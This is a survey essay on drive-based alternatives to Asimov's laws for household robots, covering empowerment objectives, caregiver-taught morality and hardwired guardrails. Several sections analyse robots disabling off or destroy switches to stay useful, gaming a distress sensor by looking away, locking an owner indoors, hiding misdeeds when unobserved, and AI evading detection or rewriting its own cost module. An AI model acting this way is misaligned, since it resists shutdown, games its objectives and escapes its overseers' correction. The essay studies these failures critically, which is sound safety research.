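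The three forms can conflict, so they also need weights, and Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's laws would require it to let the robots be destroyed, but losing them all would leave people with far fewer options in the long run. Salge and Polani therefore conjecture that a robot that looked far enough ahead would need only human empowerment, and would obey people and preserve itself as a means to that end. If so, the robot's forecast would settle the trade-offs, and nobody would have to choose the weights. But the robot would need to forecast years ahead, which the available methods couldn't do.

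### Assistants that empower people

Later researchers mostly kept human empowerment and dropped the other two forms. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues, again including Polani, published a method they called assistance via empowerment. Its appeal is that the assistant can help without working out what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) that channel capacity is hard to compute, so Du's team used a proxy. The team simulated random behavior and measured how widely the end states varied.

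*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Someone typing predictable, routine code has little influence on how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop at the next real decision. The researchers cut human-written programs at random points and had a language model estimate how likely the text after each cut was. They then trained the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

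Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The combined probability is about 85% after three words and would be 34% after the fourth, so the assistant writes three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. These are good results for a method that needs no feedback from users, though the sample is small. The assistant uses the predictability of the text as a proxy for a person's channel capacity, which it never calculates. It shows that a machine can learn when to leave a decision to a person, which is useful for a robot that takes orders. The study did not test whether the method prevents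 injury, because the assistant had no way to injure anyone.

The First Law protects every human being, while these assistants serve one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander. Their simulated assistant shared a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a user and a bystander, and could move boxes that blocked people's way. They trained one version to raise the user's empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over the future than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened:

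| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment did much better than goal inference when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements.

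Even so, a rate of 27% is far too high for a substitute for the First Law. Some of the failures were omissions, the kind of behavior that the law's inaction clause forbids. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user had nothing to gain from moving it.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The designer would also have to decide how much each person counts, and the robot would need to know what every bystander can do.

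### Options that matter to people

Empowerment gives equal weight to every distinguishable outcome, which creates another problem even with only one person in the room. In an example constructed by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot can let a person either play with seven switches that don't affect anything they want or reach any of four goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 512 possible histories over three steps, or 9 bits. With the goals, there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block all four goals.

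This example is deliberately extreme. The same researchers generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and a score based on attainable goals ranked these situations similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. In a real house, though, many distinguishable outcomes matter to nobody, such as the exact position of every speck of dust.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham put goals into the measure itself. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define the person's power as

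power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives reliable options more weight. With the suggested value of 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who has a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

The estimates of C(g) allow for human error, so the robot behaves differently from one that maximizes channel capacity. It would offer a limited number of options, since people choose badly from a very long list, and would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the robot does best by asking them to confirm an order once before it acts.

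Their formula for combining several people's power also protects those who have little. With a suitable setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to zero. This is a more principled answer to the bystander problem than adding up everyone's empowerment, but their simulation included only one person. A locked door stood between that person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without information about which square the person wanted to reach.

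The method still depends on a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and errors in either would distort the result. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. This could happen, for example, when everyone would benefit from cooperating but each expects the others to refuse.

### Whether the robot would let people switch it off

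A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, so a drive for its own empowerment gives it a reason to avoid the off switch. In the shutdown simulation, this drive favored staying out of the area around the person. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* relates empowerment to a formal measure of power, based on how well an agent could do across many possible goals. It includes a conjecture that, in certain deterministic worlds, high empowerment guarantees at least some power in this sense. A designer who gives a robot a drive for its own empowerment is therefore probably building in a mild form of power-seeking.

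Transfer empowerment counters a robot's incentive to disable its off switch, because a working switch gives a person influence over the robot. Suppose the robot is about to cross open floor next to someone who has a 10% chance of pressing the switch. The robot's empowerment over the next step is 1.92 bits, compared with 2.32 if it disables the switch. But the working switch gives the person 1 bit of transfer empowerment, since the robot moves on if they leave it alone and stays put if they press it. If both forms of empowerment count equally and the person has no other influence on the robot, the total is higher when the robot leaves the switch working.

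If the chance of a press is 50%, the robot's own empowerment drops to 1 bit. Leaving the switch working loses the robot 1.32 bits and gains it only 1, so it does better to disable the switch. A robot with these weights would accept an off switch only if nobody was likely to use it. A larger weight on transfer empowerment would help, but the designer would have to choose it for the worst case.

Even without a drive for its own empowerment, a robot that is useful to people can preserve itself for their sake, as Salge and Polani conjectured. Heitzig and Potham analyzed a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It also disables the pause button if it estimates that people are too likely to press either button, or if its help is valuable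 enough.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that it is undesirable for the robot to refuse an order to destroy itself, since it refuses only when refusing increases human power according to its own measure. But people would most want to destroy the robot if they thought its measure or its model of the world was wrong, and the robot would rely on both when deciding whether to refuse. Asimov's robots may disobey such an order only if their destruction would harm someone, whereas this robot could refuse simply because it expects to be useful.

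## Learning right and wrong from caregivers

Empowerment omits much of what people care about, such as pain and the meaning of an order. If a robot started with a few values of its own and learned morality from the people around it, they could teach it what empowerment omits. The designer would then build in much less than three laws, and caregivers would teach most of the rest.

### A robot that watches people

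Balkenius and colleagues worked out a detailed version of this idea. They argue that a robot following Asimov's laws would have to understand the rules fully, foresee their consequences, reason perfectly and always perceive its situation accurately. They object to any ethics that consists of rules from outside. Their robot would need seven abilities instead:

1. Values that come from its own body, including its essential variables.
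2. Development, through which it takes on the values of the people it lives with.
3. Social emotions, so that people's reactions work as rewards and punishments.
4. Learning from what it sees others do to each other.
5. Causal perception, to recognize who did what to whom.
6. Memory of what each action leads to.
7. A way to infer other people's goals.

In their example, a robot watches one person, say Anna, hit another, say Ben. When Ben cries out, the robot lowers the value of hitting, as it would if it had hit Ben itself. If a cry is worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value of hitting drops from 0 to −0.5 after one scene and to −0.75 after two. The robot also learns that Anna is likely to hit someone again, so it can step in sooner next time.

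What the robot should learn about Ben is less clear. Balkenius and colleagues note that an observer might value a victim less because he gets hit, or value him more to compensate, and that both occur. The first would be disastrous in a robot meant to protect people, because it would care less about Ben the more often Anna hit him.

A robot can learn right and wrong from caregivers only if it already treats a cry as bad. In simulations by Yoshida and Man, agents ignored a partner's hunger until it became part of their own drive. The designer therefore still has to build in an aversion to distress, and caregivers can only teach the robot what causes it. An innate First Law would also use distress as its proxy for harm.

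Some evidence suggests that people judge harm from simple physical cues, which a robot could measure. In an experiment that Balkenius and colleagues cite, participants watched pairs of animations in which a fireball harmed an object, and chose the one where the harm was more severe. A model based on factors such as force and distance predicted 80% of their choices. But a robot can't tell from movement alone that a parent is pulling a splinter out of a crying child's finger. Without understanding the parent's goal, it might learn that the parent is dangerous.

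To infer a person's goal, the robot would simulate how they would move if they wanted to approach an object, avoid it or ignore it, and pick the simulation closest to their actual movement. It could then help or hinder them. Infants seem to understand this difference early, since at 6 and 10 months they prefer a figure that pushes a climber up a hill to one that pushes the climber down. Inferring goals would not be enough to prevent harm, though. If a toddler walked toward an open staircase, the robot would infer that she wanted to reach it and treat helping her get there as helpful, unless it also predicted that she would fall.

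The memory of consequences could help with that. The robot would store pairs of actions and outcomes and search them in either direction. If it wanted Ben to stop crying, it could look for an action that had ended crying before. Balkenius and colleagues call this compassion, but their paper is an outline, and they did not build a robot with all seven abilities.

### Emotions as numbers

For the social emotions, Balkenius and colleagues adapt a model that Edmund Rolls published in 1990. It describes an emotional state with four numbers, none of them negative. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief when the bad thing doesn't. The valence V of the state E is a weighted sum:

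V(E) = hope − fear + relief − frustration

In the paper, this is a dot product with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The paper lists frustration third among the dimensions, which would make it positive. But in the text, hope and relief are positive and fear and frustration are negative, so the weights fit only if the order is hope, fear, relief, frustration.

The model needs four numbers because people can expect something good and something bad at once. A robot about to take scissors from a child might have a hope of 0.5 that the parent will approve and a fear of 0.5 that the child will scream. Its valence is zero, the same as if it expected nothing. A second weighted sum, for arousal, distinguishes the two cases. If all four emotions have a weight of 1, the robot's arousal is 1.0 with the scissors and zero when it expects nothing. The designer can use arousal to decide how attentive the robot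 should be.

Shame and pride, the expectations of blame and praise, are the social versions of fear and hope. After someone reacts to the robot, the new valence is the valence of what happened minus the valence of what the robot expected:

| What the robot expected | What happened | New valence | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise (0.8) | No reaction (0) | −0.8 | None, but similar to frustration |
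| A scolding (−0.6) | No reaction (0) | +0.6 | None, but similar to relief |
| Mild praise (0.3) | Lavish praise (0.9) | +0.6 | Embarrassment |
| A mild scolding (−0.2) | A harsh scolding (−0.9) | −0.7 | Humiliation |

The formula in the third row doesn't quite fit the paper's description of embarrassment as a negative emotion, because it makes unexpectedly lavish praise pleasant. A robot with this formula would have no reason to be uncomfortable with praise it didn't deserve.

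Because the formula resembles the error signal in reinforcement learning, the robot can use valence to learn which actions to choose. The expected reactions of other people count in that choice, which is both the main attraction of the model and its main weakness for a robot that learns from caregivers.

### Plans for raising robots

In 2018 Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed a roadmap with the more modest aim of building a robot that learns what people find socially acceptable. Its designers wouldn't first have to solve moral dilemmas on which people disagree. The robot would learn from people's reactions, which would also define what counts as acceptable.

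Hamburg, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots*, also want people to raise robots, but they specify more in advance about how the robot should turn out. They propose giving it prosocial goals, which benefit others, and letting it develop more complex ones over time. They compare a good robot to a domesticated animal. Their plan is closer to an innate First Law than the 2018 roadmap is, because the robot aims to help others whether or not anyone approves.

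Hamburg and colleagues tested part of the plan in a simulation of rats. Young rats huddle for warmth, and researchers think this contributes to later altruistic behavior. The simulated animal first huddled with one of two groups and formed an association with it. When a signal from its heat-producing fat fell below a threshold, it became an adult and could comfort others in distress. Across 100 trials of 400 steps each, the adults clearly favored the group they had huddled with, and that group spent more of its time in comfort. When the researchers removed the early associations, the adults comforted both groups equally.

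The simulation shows that early experience can influence later helping, and that the strength of the association alone can explain whom the agent helps. But this is a problem for implementing the First Law, which protects every human being, because only the agents without an attachment were fair. A household robot with the same mechanism might rescue its own family and neglect a visitor. The simulation also involved no robot or human caregiver, so it is weak evidence about either.

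*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes building in only the First Law, as a hard constraint to maximize other people's well-being, and having the robot learn the other two from experience. The robot would learn that disobedience leads to harm and that it has to exist to prevent harm. This would avoid some of the trouble with ranking the drives, because obedience and self-protection would matter only as means to the First Law. But the robot would learn to obey only to the extent that disobeying hurts someone. If it refused to bring its owner a newspaper, it might never see enough harm to learn to obey such requests.

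*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (Morasso, 2026) gives a more philosophical reason for raising robots. Morasso argues that large AI models are "ethically-agnostic" because they have no body, while people's ethics grow out of a body, a childhood and contact with others. He favors building "baby robots" with minimal abilities and having people educate them. Morasso offers no experiment. Even if he is right about where human ethics comes from, his argument is incomplete, because a body and a childhood can't be enough to make someone ethical when cruel people had both.

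### Robots in the care of people

Experiments with caregivers have mostly tested how care affects learning in general. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues took inspiration from attachment, the bond that lets an infant use a caregiver as a safe base for exploring. They put AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a children's play mat with colorful toys, where it had to learn to recognize what it saw.

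The robot's essential variable was arousal, which rose when it recalled a scene poorly or had to adjust its categories. When arousal was low, the robot turned to the right to find something new. At a middle level, it stayed still and learned. A sudden peak made it bark, and a sustained high level made it move its head around to look for a person. Stroking its back or showing it a face lowered its arousal.

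In the first experiment, an experimenter either answered every call for attention or gave the robot a few strokes at the start and then left it alone. Each style of care had ten runs of ten minutes. The robot's average recall error was 0.35 with attentive care and 0.65 without. How much it had to adjust its categories differed much less, at 0.60 and 0.64. The neglected robot spent more of its time looking for help and less of it learning. Hiolle and colleagues point out that the effect depends on their slow learning algorithms, which need repeated views of the same thing, so a robot that learned from a single view wouldn't have shown it.

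The second experiment tested whether ordinary people would provide the care. At the London Science Museum, 21 adults spent three minutes with a "needy" AIBO and three with an "independent" one that rarely asked for help. Half met the needy one first. The ratings are on a five-point scale:

| Measure | Needy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 |
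| Perceived autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 |
| Touch recorded by the robot's sensors | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The differences in the ratings, including people's greater willingness to help the needy robot, were statistically significant, but the difference in how much they stroked it wasn't. They did make fewer negative gestures toward the needy robot, such as holding it down or handling it roughly. It also reacted faster, which may be why they enjoyed it more. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that this was a baby robot and that patting would calm it, so the study doesn't show that a robot can get care from people who know nothing about it.

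*A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hiolle, 2015), later work that partly used the humanoid robot Nao, found that a robot with such an attachment system can adapt its social behavior to how responsive a person is. That could make the robot easier to live with, but it also means that neglect would change how it behaves.

Angelica Lim's experiments come closer to emotional upbringing. Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016) describes how she had caregivers comfort or scold a robot in distress, for example from a hot motor or a low battery. When comforted in a slow, sorrowful voice, the robot later expressed distress with slow speech and movements. When scolded, it later used the intense, aggressive patterns that people associate with anger. The robot learned only how to express its own state, and the article reports no test of how it treated people.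 Even so, a strong household robot that moves abruptly whenever its motors overheat could hurt someone.

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews an experiment that came closer to teaching a robot good and bad. Cynthia Breazeal's group spoke to the robot Leonardo the way adults speak to infants, and taught it that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good. This shows that a caregiver's tone can teach a robot that something is good or bad even if the designer never mentioned it. Leonardo learned about toys, though, and a moral lesson would have to be about actions.

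*Less is More* (2025) reports that a robot learns language better when its caregiver's responses depend on what it has just done and come soon after. Moral lessons in a household would often come late. If the robot breaks a vase at noon and its owner scolds it at six, while it is setting the table, it may learn not to set the table.

Recent work with human tutors still concerns physical skills. *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026) studies tutors who guide a robot's movements while the robot's earlier learning also shapes the motion, and argues that this makes learning more stable. If moral learning worked the same way, early lessons would be hard to displace, whether the caregivers who taught them were kind or cruel.

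### Problems with learning from people

The best argument for this approach is that it can teach a robot what the laws leave undefined. No sensor detects a breach of privacy, but a robot that sees a teenager's face when someone reads her diary can learn to leave the diary alone. Balkenius and colleagues add that a robot that learned a moral behavior from experience will be able to recognize the situation again, whereas a robot with an abstract rule may not know when the rule applies.

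This works only for situations similar to those the robot has experienced. Balkenius and colleagues say their robot would have trouble learning that flying a flag upside down is a terrible thing to do in some community, because people's reactions are subtle and the offense depends on what the flag symbolizes. Language would help, and they are open to adding explicit moral rules once the robot can connect the words to its experience. The robot could then learn the Three Laws as rules of this kind.

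Balkenius and colleagues accept that a robot's morality will depend on where it spends its formative years, and they ask how good people are as models. They cite a classic experiment in which young children watched someone attack a doll. When the children later played with the doll, they were more likely to be aggressive toward it than children who hadn't seen the attack. A robot that sees one person hit another can therefore learn from the victim's reaction not to hit, or it can learn to hit by copying the attacker.

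Even good caregivers approve of some wrong things and disapprove of some right ones. For example, an owner may be annoyed when a robot reminds him to take his medicine and pleased when it lets him forget. Balkenius and colleagues expect the robot to learn only what people think is right, which they distinguish from what is actually right.

Shame is also a weak moral motive because it depends on getting caught. Suppose a robot gains 0.3 by shoving the cat off the sofa to finish vacuuming sooner, and loses 0.9 if its owner scolds it. With the owner in the room, the robot leaves the cat alone. If there is only a 20% chance that the owner will find out, the expected loss is 0.18, so the robot shoves the cat. It may also learn to hide what it did. A designer shouldn't rely on approval alone, since an aversion to the cat's distress would still work when the owner is out.

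Giving the robot bodily values to start from is also risky. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot that could feel pain might develop something like a survival instinct and try to remove the sources of its pain, possibly including people. They also ask whether it would be right to inflict pain on a machine to make it empathetic.

Finally, a robot that learns from reactions has to make mistakes before anyone can react to them. *Less is More* describes a simulated caregiver who at first accepts vague pointing and becomes stricter with each success. This is a sensible way to teach pointing, but no parent would accept even a small burn while a robot learns to carry tea safely. A robot that learns by watching others makes fewer mistakes itself, but someone still gets hurt in the events it watches.

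The robot could also imagine mistakes instead of making them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses its own experience to imagine how an action would affect its surroundings and other agents, and has a built-in motivation to avoid bad effects. But a robot that has never seen hot oil spill has little experience to help it imagine the resulting burn.

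*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* suggests limiting what such a robot can do until it understands what is good for people. Someone would then have to decide when it has learned enough. Balkenius and colleagues propose comparing robots with different upbringings in scenes like the one with Anna and Ben, and these scenes could also serve as a test. The test would identify a robot that had learned to ignore Ben, but it would reveal little about how the robot behaves near stairs or hot oil, or in an empty house.

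## How a robot can satisfy its drives and break the laws

A learning robot repeats whatever lowers its drives. A designer who gives it a drive to reduce people's distress hopes it will learn to help them, but the drive responds only to distress that the robot perceives. The robot can often get rid of the distress it perceives with less effort than helping would take.

### Looking away

Suppose a household robot rates the distress in people's faces from 0 to 1. The set value is 0 and the drive is the square of the gap, as in the battery example. A child falls and hurts her knee, her face scores 0.8, and the drive rises to 0.64. The robot will earn a reward of 0.64 when the score returns to 0. The score drops at step 5 if the robot helps her feel better, but at step 1 if it turns its camera to the wall.

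With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward at step t counts for 0.9^(t − 1) of its full value:

- Helping: 0.64 × 0.9⁴ = 0.42
- Looking away: 0.64 × 0.9⁰ = 0.64

The robot learns to look away without planning to. While exploring, it will sooner or later turn its head by chance, and the reward makes it more likely to do so again. Keramati and Gutkin's proof still holds, but the variable the robot keeps near its set value is only a camera reading.

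The robot also learns not to check on the child. If it looks back at step 6 and she is still in pain, the drive jumps again and subtracts 0.38 from its total, leaving 0.26. Looking away gives a higher total than helping only if the robot keeps looking away until at least step 12.

People sometimes do the same. Steven Byrnes, who studies how researchers might make brain-like AI safe, explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) that someone who empathizes with a suffering person feels bad too and wants the feeling to stop. That usually leads them to help, but it can also lead them to shut the sufferer out, as in compassion fatigue.

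### Possible repairs

The designer could give the robot a memory that holds the drive at the last distress the robot saw, so that looking away earns no reward. But the memory has to fade, or a scraped knee could keep the drive active for a month. If the remembered distress fades by 10% per step, looking away is worth 0.45, which is still more than helping. If it fades by 5%, looking away is worth 0.33, which is less than helping. But if helping takes ten steps instead of five, helping is worth only 0.25, and looking away is again the better option. The memory therefore has to fade most slowly for the people who are hardest to help. Memory also has no effect on distress the robot has never seen, so a robot that associates playgrounds with crying could just stay away from them.

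With a world model, which predicts what the robot can't currently see, the drive would respond to the robot's estimate of the child's distress even when the camera points away from the playground. The estimate can be wrong, though, and a robot that rarely looks gets little evidence to correct it.

A better model also doesn't stop the robot from cheering the child up instead of helping with her injury. Suppose she has broken her arm, and a piece of candy will make her smile at step 2. The candy scores 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.58, more than the 0.42 for proper help, even if the model predicts her smile perfectly. The designer would want the drive to depend on the injury, but the robot has learned the model for itself, and nobody has labeled the part that represents injuries.

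Or the designer could penalize the robot for every step it spends looking away from someone in distress. A penalty of c at every step from now on adds up to c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, after discounting. Anything above about 0.022 per step is enough to make helping the better option. That is a small penalty, but it also applies when the robot fetches a bandage from the next room. If the designer exempts such errands, the robot has a reason to spend a long time looking for bandages. The penalty also doesn't discourage the robot from handing over the candy, because it can do that while looking at the child.

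### Protecting people too much

An inaction clause without a limit causes the opposite problem. Suppose an elderly owner walks to the store every day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fall. The designer has scored a serious fall at 1,000 points of harm and an angry shout at 1, so each walk has an expected harm of 1. The robot locks the front door. The owner shouts 20 times in the first week and then gives up. Ignoring discounting, by day 21 the locked door has caused less total harm under this scoring than the walks would be expected to cause, and the gap keeps growing.

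The robot won't obey the owner's order to open the door, because obeying orders ranks below the First Law. A distress sensor helps only while the owner protests, so the robot scores highest once the owner stops objecting.

A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an online article with a mathematical model of how training shapes an AI's motives, gives a more extreme version. Someone who wants to be healthier gives a powerful AI a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user hopes for exercise tips and encouragement, but the AI would score higher by forcing the user to do cardio forever and stopping anyone who tries to intervene. The heart rate and steps are real, so the AI isn't cheating its sensors.

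A robot can also over-protect people because its drive treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a drive to keep small children away from stairs rewards distance, which is only a means of preventing falls. If the stairs were the only way out of a burning house, a robot with this drive would still block the children from using them.

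Counting lost empowerment as a harm would discourage the robot from locking the door, and so would a higher threshold for risks that people choose for themselves. That threshold would require the robot to judge whether someone is really choosing the risk. An adult heading for the stairs usually is and a toddler isn't, but even family members find it hard to judge when a person with dementia wants to go out at three in the morning.

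### Goals that part from their drives

So far the robot has done what its drive rewards. But a developing robot also forms its own goals, which can diverge from the drive that shaped them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right end of the level, where the coin always was during training. Both goals earned the same reward during training, so the reward couldn't distinguish them.

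A household robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it grows up in a nursery where children cry when they fall on the bare floor but hardly ever when they fall on a soft mat. It may learn to carry children to the mat. This reduces crying for years, until someone puts the mat next to a hot radiator. The innate drive hasn't changed, but it can punish the robot and correct the learned goal only after a child gets burned.

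The correction may also never come. An agent learns only from rewards it receives, so a person who has never tried a drug doesn't crave it and can decide to avoid it. A robot attached to its learned goal could likewise avoid situations that would change that goal. For example, a robot that refuses to let children off the mat never finds out that most of the floor is safe.

Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how innate drives connect to learned goals. In his model, the genes build drives into the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex learns its picture of the world from scratch. The genes can't specify in advance which pattern of cortical activity will stand for a friend's insult, so the brain must somehow attach innate reactions to concepts it acquires later. He calls this a symbol grounding problem and gives two sketches of how it might be solved, which he presents as plausible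 rather than established.

Baby geese fix on something as their mother 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and then follow it. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out something mother-like during those hours and trains a second, learned detector to recognize it. Learning then stops for good. A robot could learn to recognize its family this way. Later experience couldn't corrupt what it had learned, but also couldn't correct a mistake like those of geese that have fixed on boots and boxes.

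In the other sketch, a small child is innately afraid of unfamiliar adults. When a stranger stays for a while, plays and does no harm, the child learns to expect safety, and the innate circuit then follows that expectation. This design is more flexible, and parents want a child to adapt this way. But a robot's innate alarm about children near stairs would also fade after a hundred uneventful afternoons, even though the stairs would be just as dangerous.

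A drive that correctly detects another person's feelings can still trigger the wrong response, so a designer who copied only the detection of pain would not make a robot kind. Byrnes thinks that seeing someone get punched weakly activates the same reaction as getting punched, because the two concepts overlap in the brain. Depending on which circuit receives this signal, the result may be concern or, if the victim is a rival, pleasure.

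### Riegler's paradox of autonomy

Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, suggests that problems like these come with autonomy itself. Engineers judge a robot by its output, such as whether a robotic lawn mower cuts the grass. Animals instead act to control their input, or what they sense, as when they drink to stop feeling thirsty. Personal robots need more and more autonomy because people are so unpredictable, but a truly autonomous robot would control its own input for its own purposes. An instruction would then trigger some change in the robot without determining which one, so the autonomy people want in a helper would make it impossible to direct.

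Observers can't easily find out what such a robot is controlling, either. Riegler considers a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs. There are about 4 billion ways to wire it, and someone who sees only its behavior would have to search through them.

The robot that looks away from the child supports the first half of Riegler's argument. Its designer was thinking of an output, a comforted child, but the robot controlled an input. The second half is weaker, because a robot that controls its inputs can still take instructions if one of those inputs is the number of outstanding orders. People are autonomous in Riegler's sense too, and they follow instructions all the time. Designers also have an advantage over Riegler's observer because they can record every internal state of the robot, although in a large neural network much of that record would still need interpreting.

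Riegler sees a possible way out in domestication, which turned wild animals with purposes of their own into useful ones. But domestication rarely works, he says, citing Jared Diamond: people domesticated only 14 of 148 mammal species, because the others failed at least one of six conditions. The animals must be cheap to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily, and live in a hierarchy whose leader a human can replace. Riegler compares Asimov's laws to the pleasant disposition, and a reliable method of choosing actions in unexpected situations to the lack of panic. He adds that the conditions for machines might be entirely different and impossible to meet.

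The low success rate is weak evidence about robots, since nobody designed the 134 species that failed. The comparison is more useful as an argument for innate drives. Breeders made horses manageable by changing, over many generations, what horses were like before any training, not by explaining rules to them. But a pleasant disposition is a much weaker requirement than the First Law, because a gentle horse still kicks now and then. Cats don't count as domesticated by Riegler's standard, because they don't obey commands. Yet millions of people live safely with them, so the Second Law may be less essential to a safe companion than the First.

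### Hardwired guardrails and maternal instincts

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have both proposed giving machines fixed innate motives. LeCun's plan is more detailed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* outlines an architecture of six modules, including a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a cost module that measures the machine's discomfort. One part of the cost module learns to predict future discomfort. The other part, the intrinsic cost, is hardwired and can't learn. It covers damage to the machine and violations of built-in limits on its behavior. The machine plans its actions to keep this cost low.

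In August 2025 LeCun described the built-in limits as guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he calls them the machine equivalent of instincts or drives and considers two essential, submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some simpler rules he would add, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, particularly while holding a kitchen knife. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said systems should be safe "by design" and contrasted this with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

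A fixed penalty for harm prevents one kind of failure, because the robot can't gradually learn to mind harm less. The simple rules also look feasible. A robot can measure the speed of its arm, and engineers know how to approach detecting a nearby person. Empathy is much harder, because the module has to register how someone else is doing. If it relies on a camera, the robot can still turn the camera away.

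Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* that Hinton wants these instincts to counter AI's tendency to seek more control. As illuminem summarizes his argument, a mother controlled by her baby is the only working model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, but he and Hinton differ about obedience. Hinton told CNN that trying to make AI submit is misguided, whereas LeCun makes submission one of his two main guardrails. In Asimov's terms, Hinton would rely on something like the First Law, and LeCun wants the Second as well.

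Hinton's example shows that an innate motive can make a stronger party serve a weaker one. But a mother doesn't let her baby decide what is good for it. She rightly uses playpens and stair gates, but an adult confined in this way would be like the owner behind the locked door. The baby also controls her mostly by crying, which is only a proxy for its needs, and some tired parents block out the sound with earplugs.

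### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard problem in the intrinsic cost module, which he compares to human innate drives. His account of the brain explains why the module is hard to write. Engineers would have to finish it before the machine has learned any concepts, yet empathy has to apply to concepts such as a disappointed friend. The world model also keeps changing as the machine learns, so a signal that the fixed module reads could stop representing a person in pain and start representing something else.

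*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller", a module that reconfigures the machine's planner when a plan unexpectedly turns out not to be prosocial. The reply concedes that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could change any part of itself, including the cost module that was supposed to be immutable. A sufficiently capable robot could thus satisfy a hardwired drive by modifying its own hardware.

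Byrnes recommends working out how human social instincts operate, so that designers might borrow the useful ones as innate motives. In a note added to his article, he says he has since made good progress on this but much more work remains.

Byrnes's later *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* criticizes rewards that depend only on outward behavior. If a robot loses points whenever its sensors register a broken rule, it can learn either to obey the rule or to stop the sensors from registering violations. Byrnes expects capable AI to end up interfering with detection and hiding that it does so. A critic in the discussion answers that a scheme is attractive only if it earns reward within the period over which the AI's rewards count, which is currently short, and that Byrnes has shown only that scheming might happen. Byrnes worries that an AI trained for short-term aims may accidentally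 acquire long-term ones.

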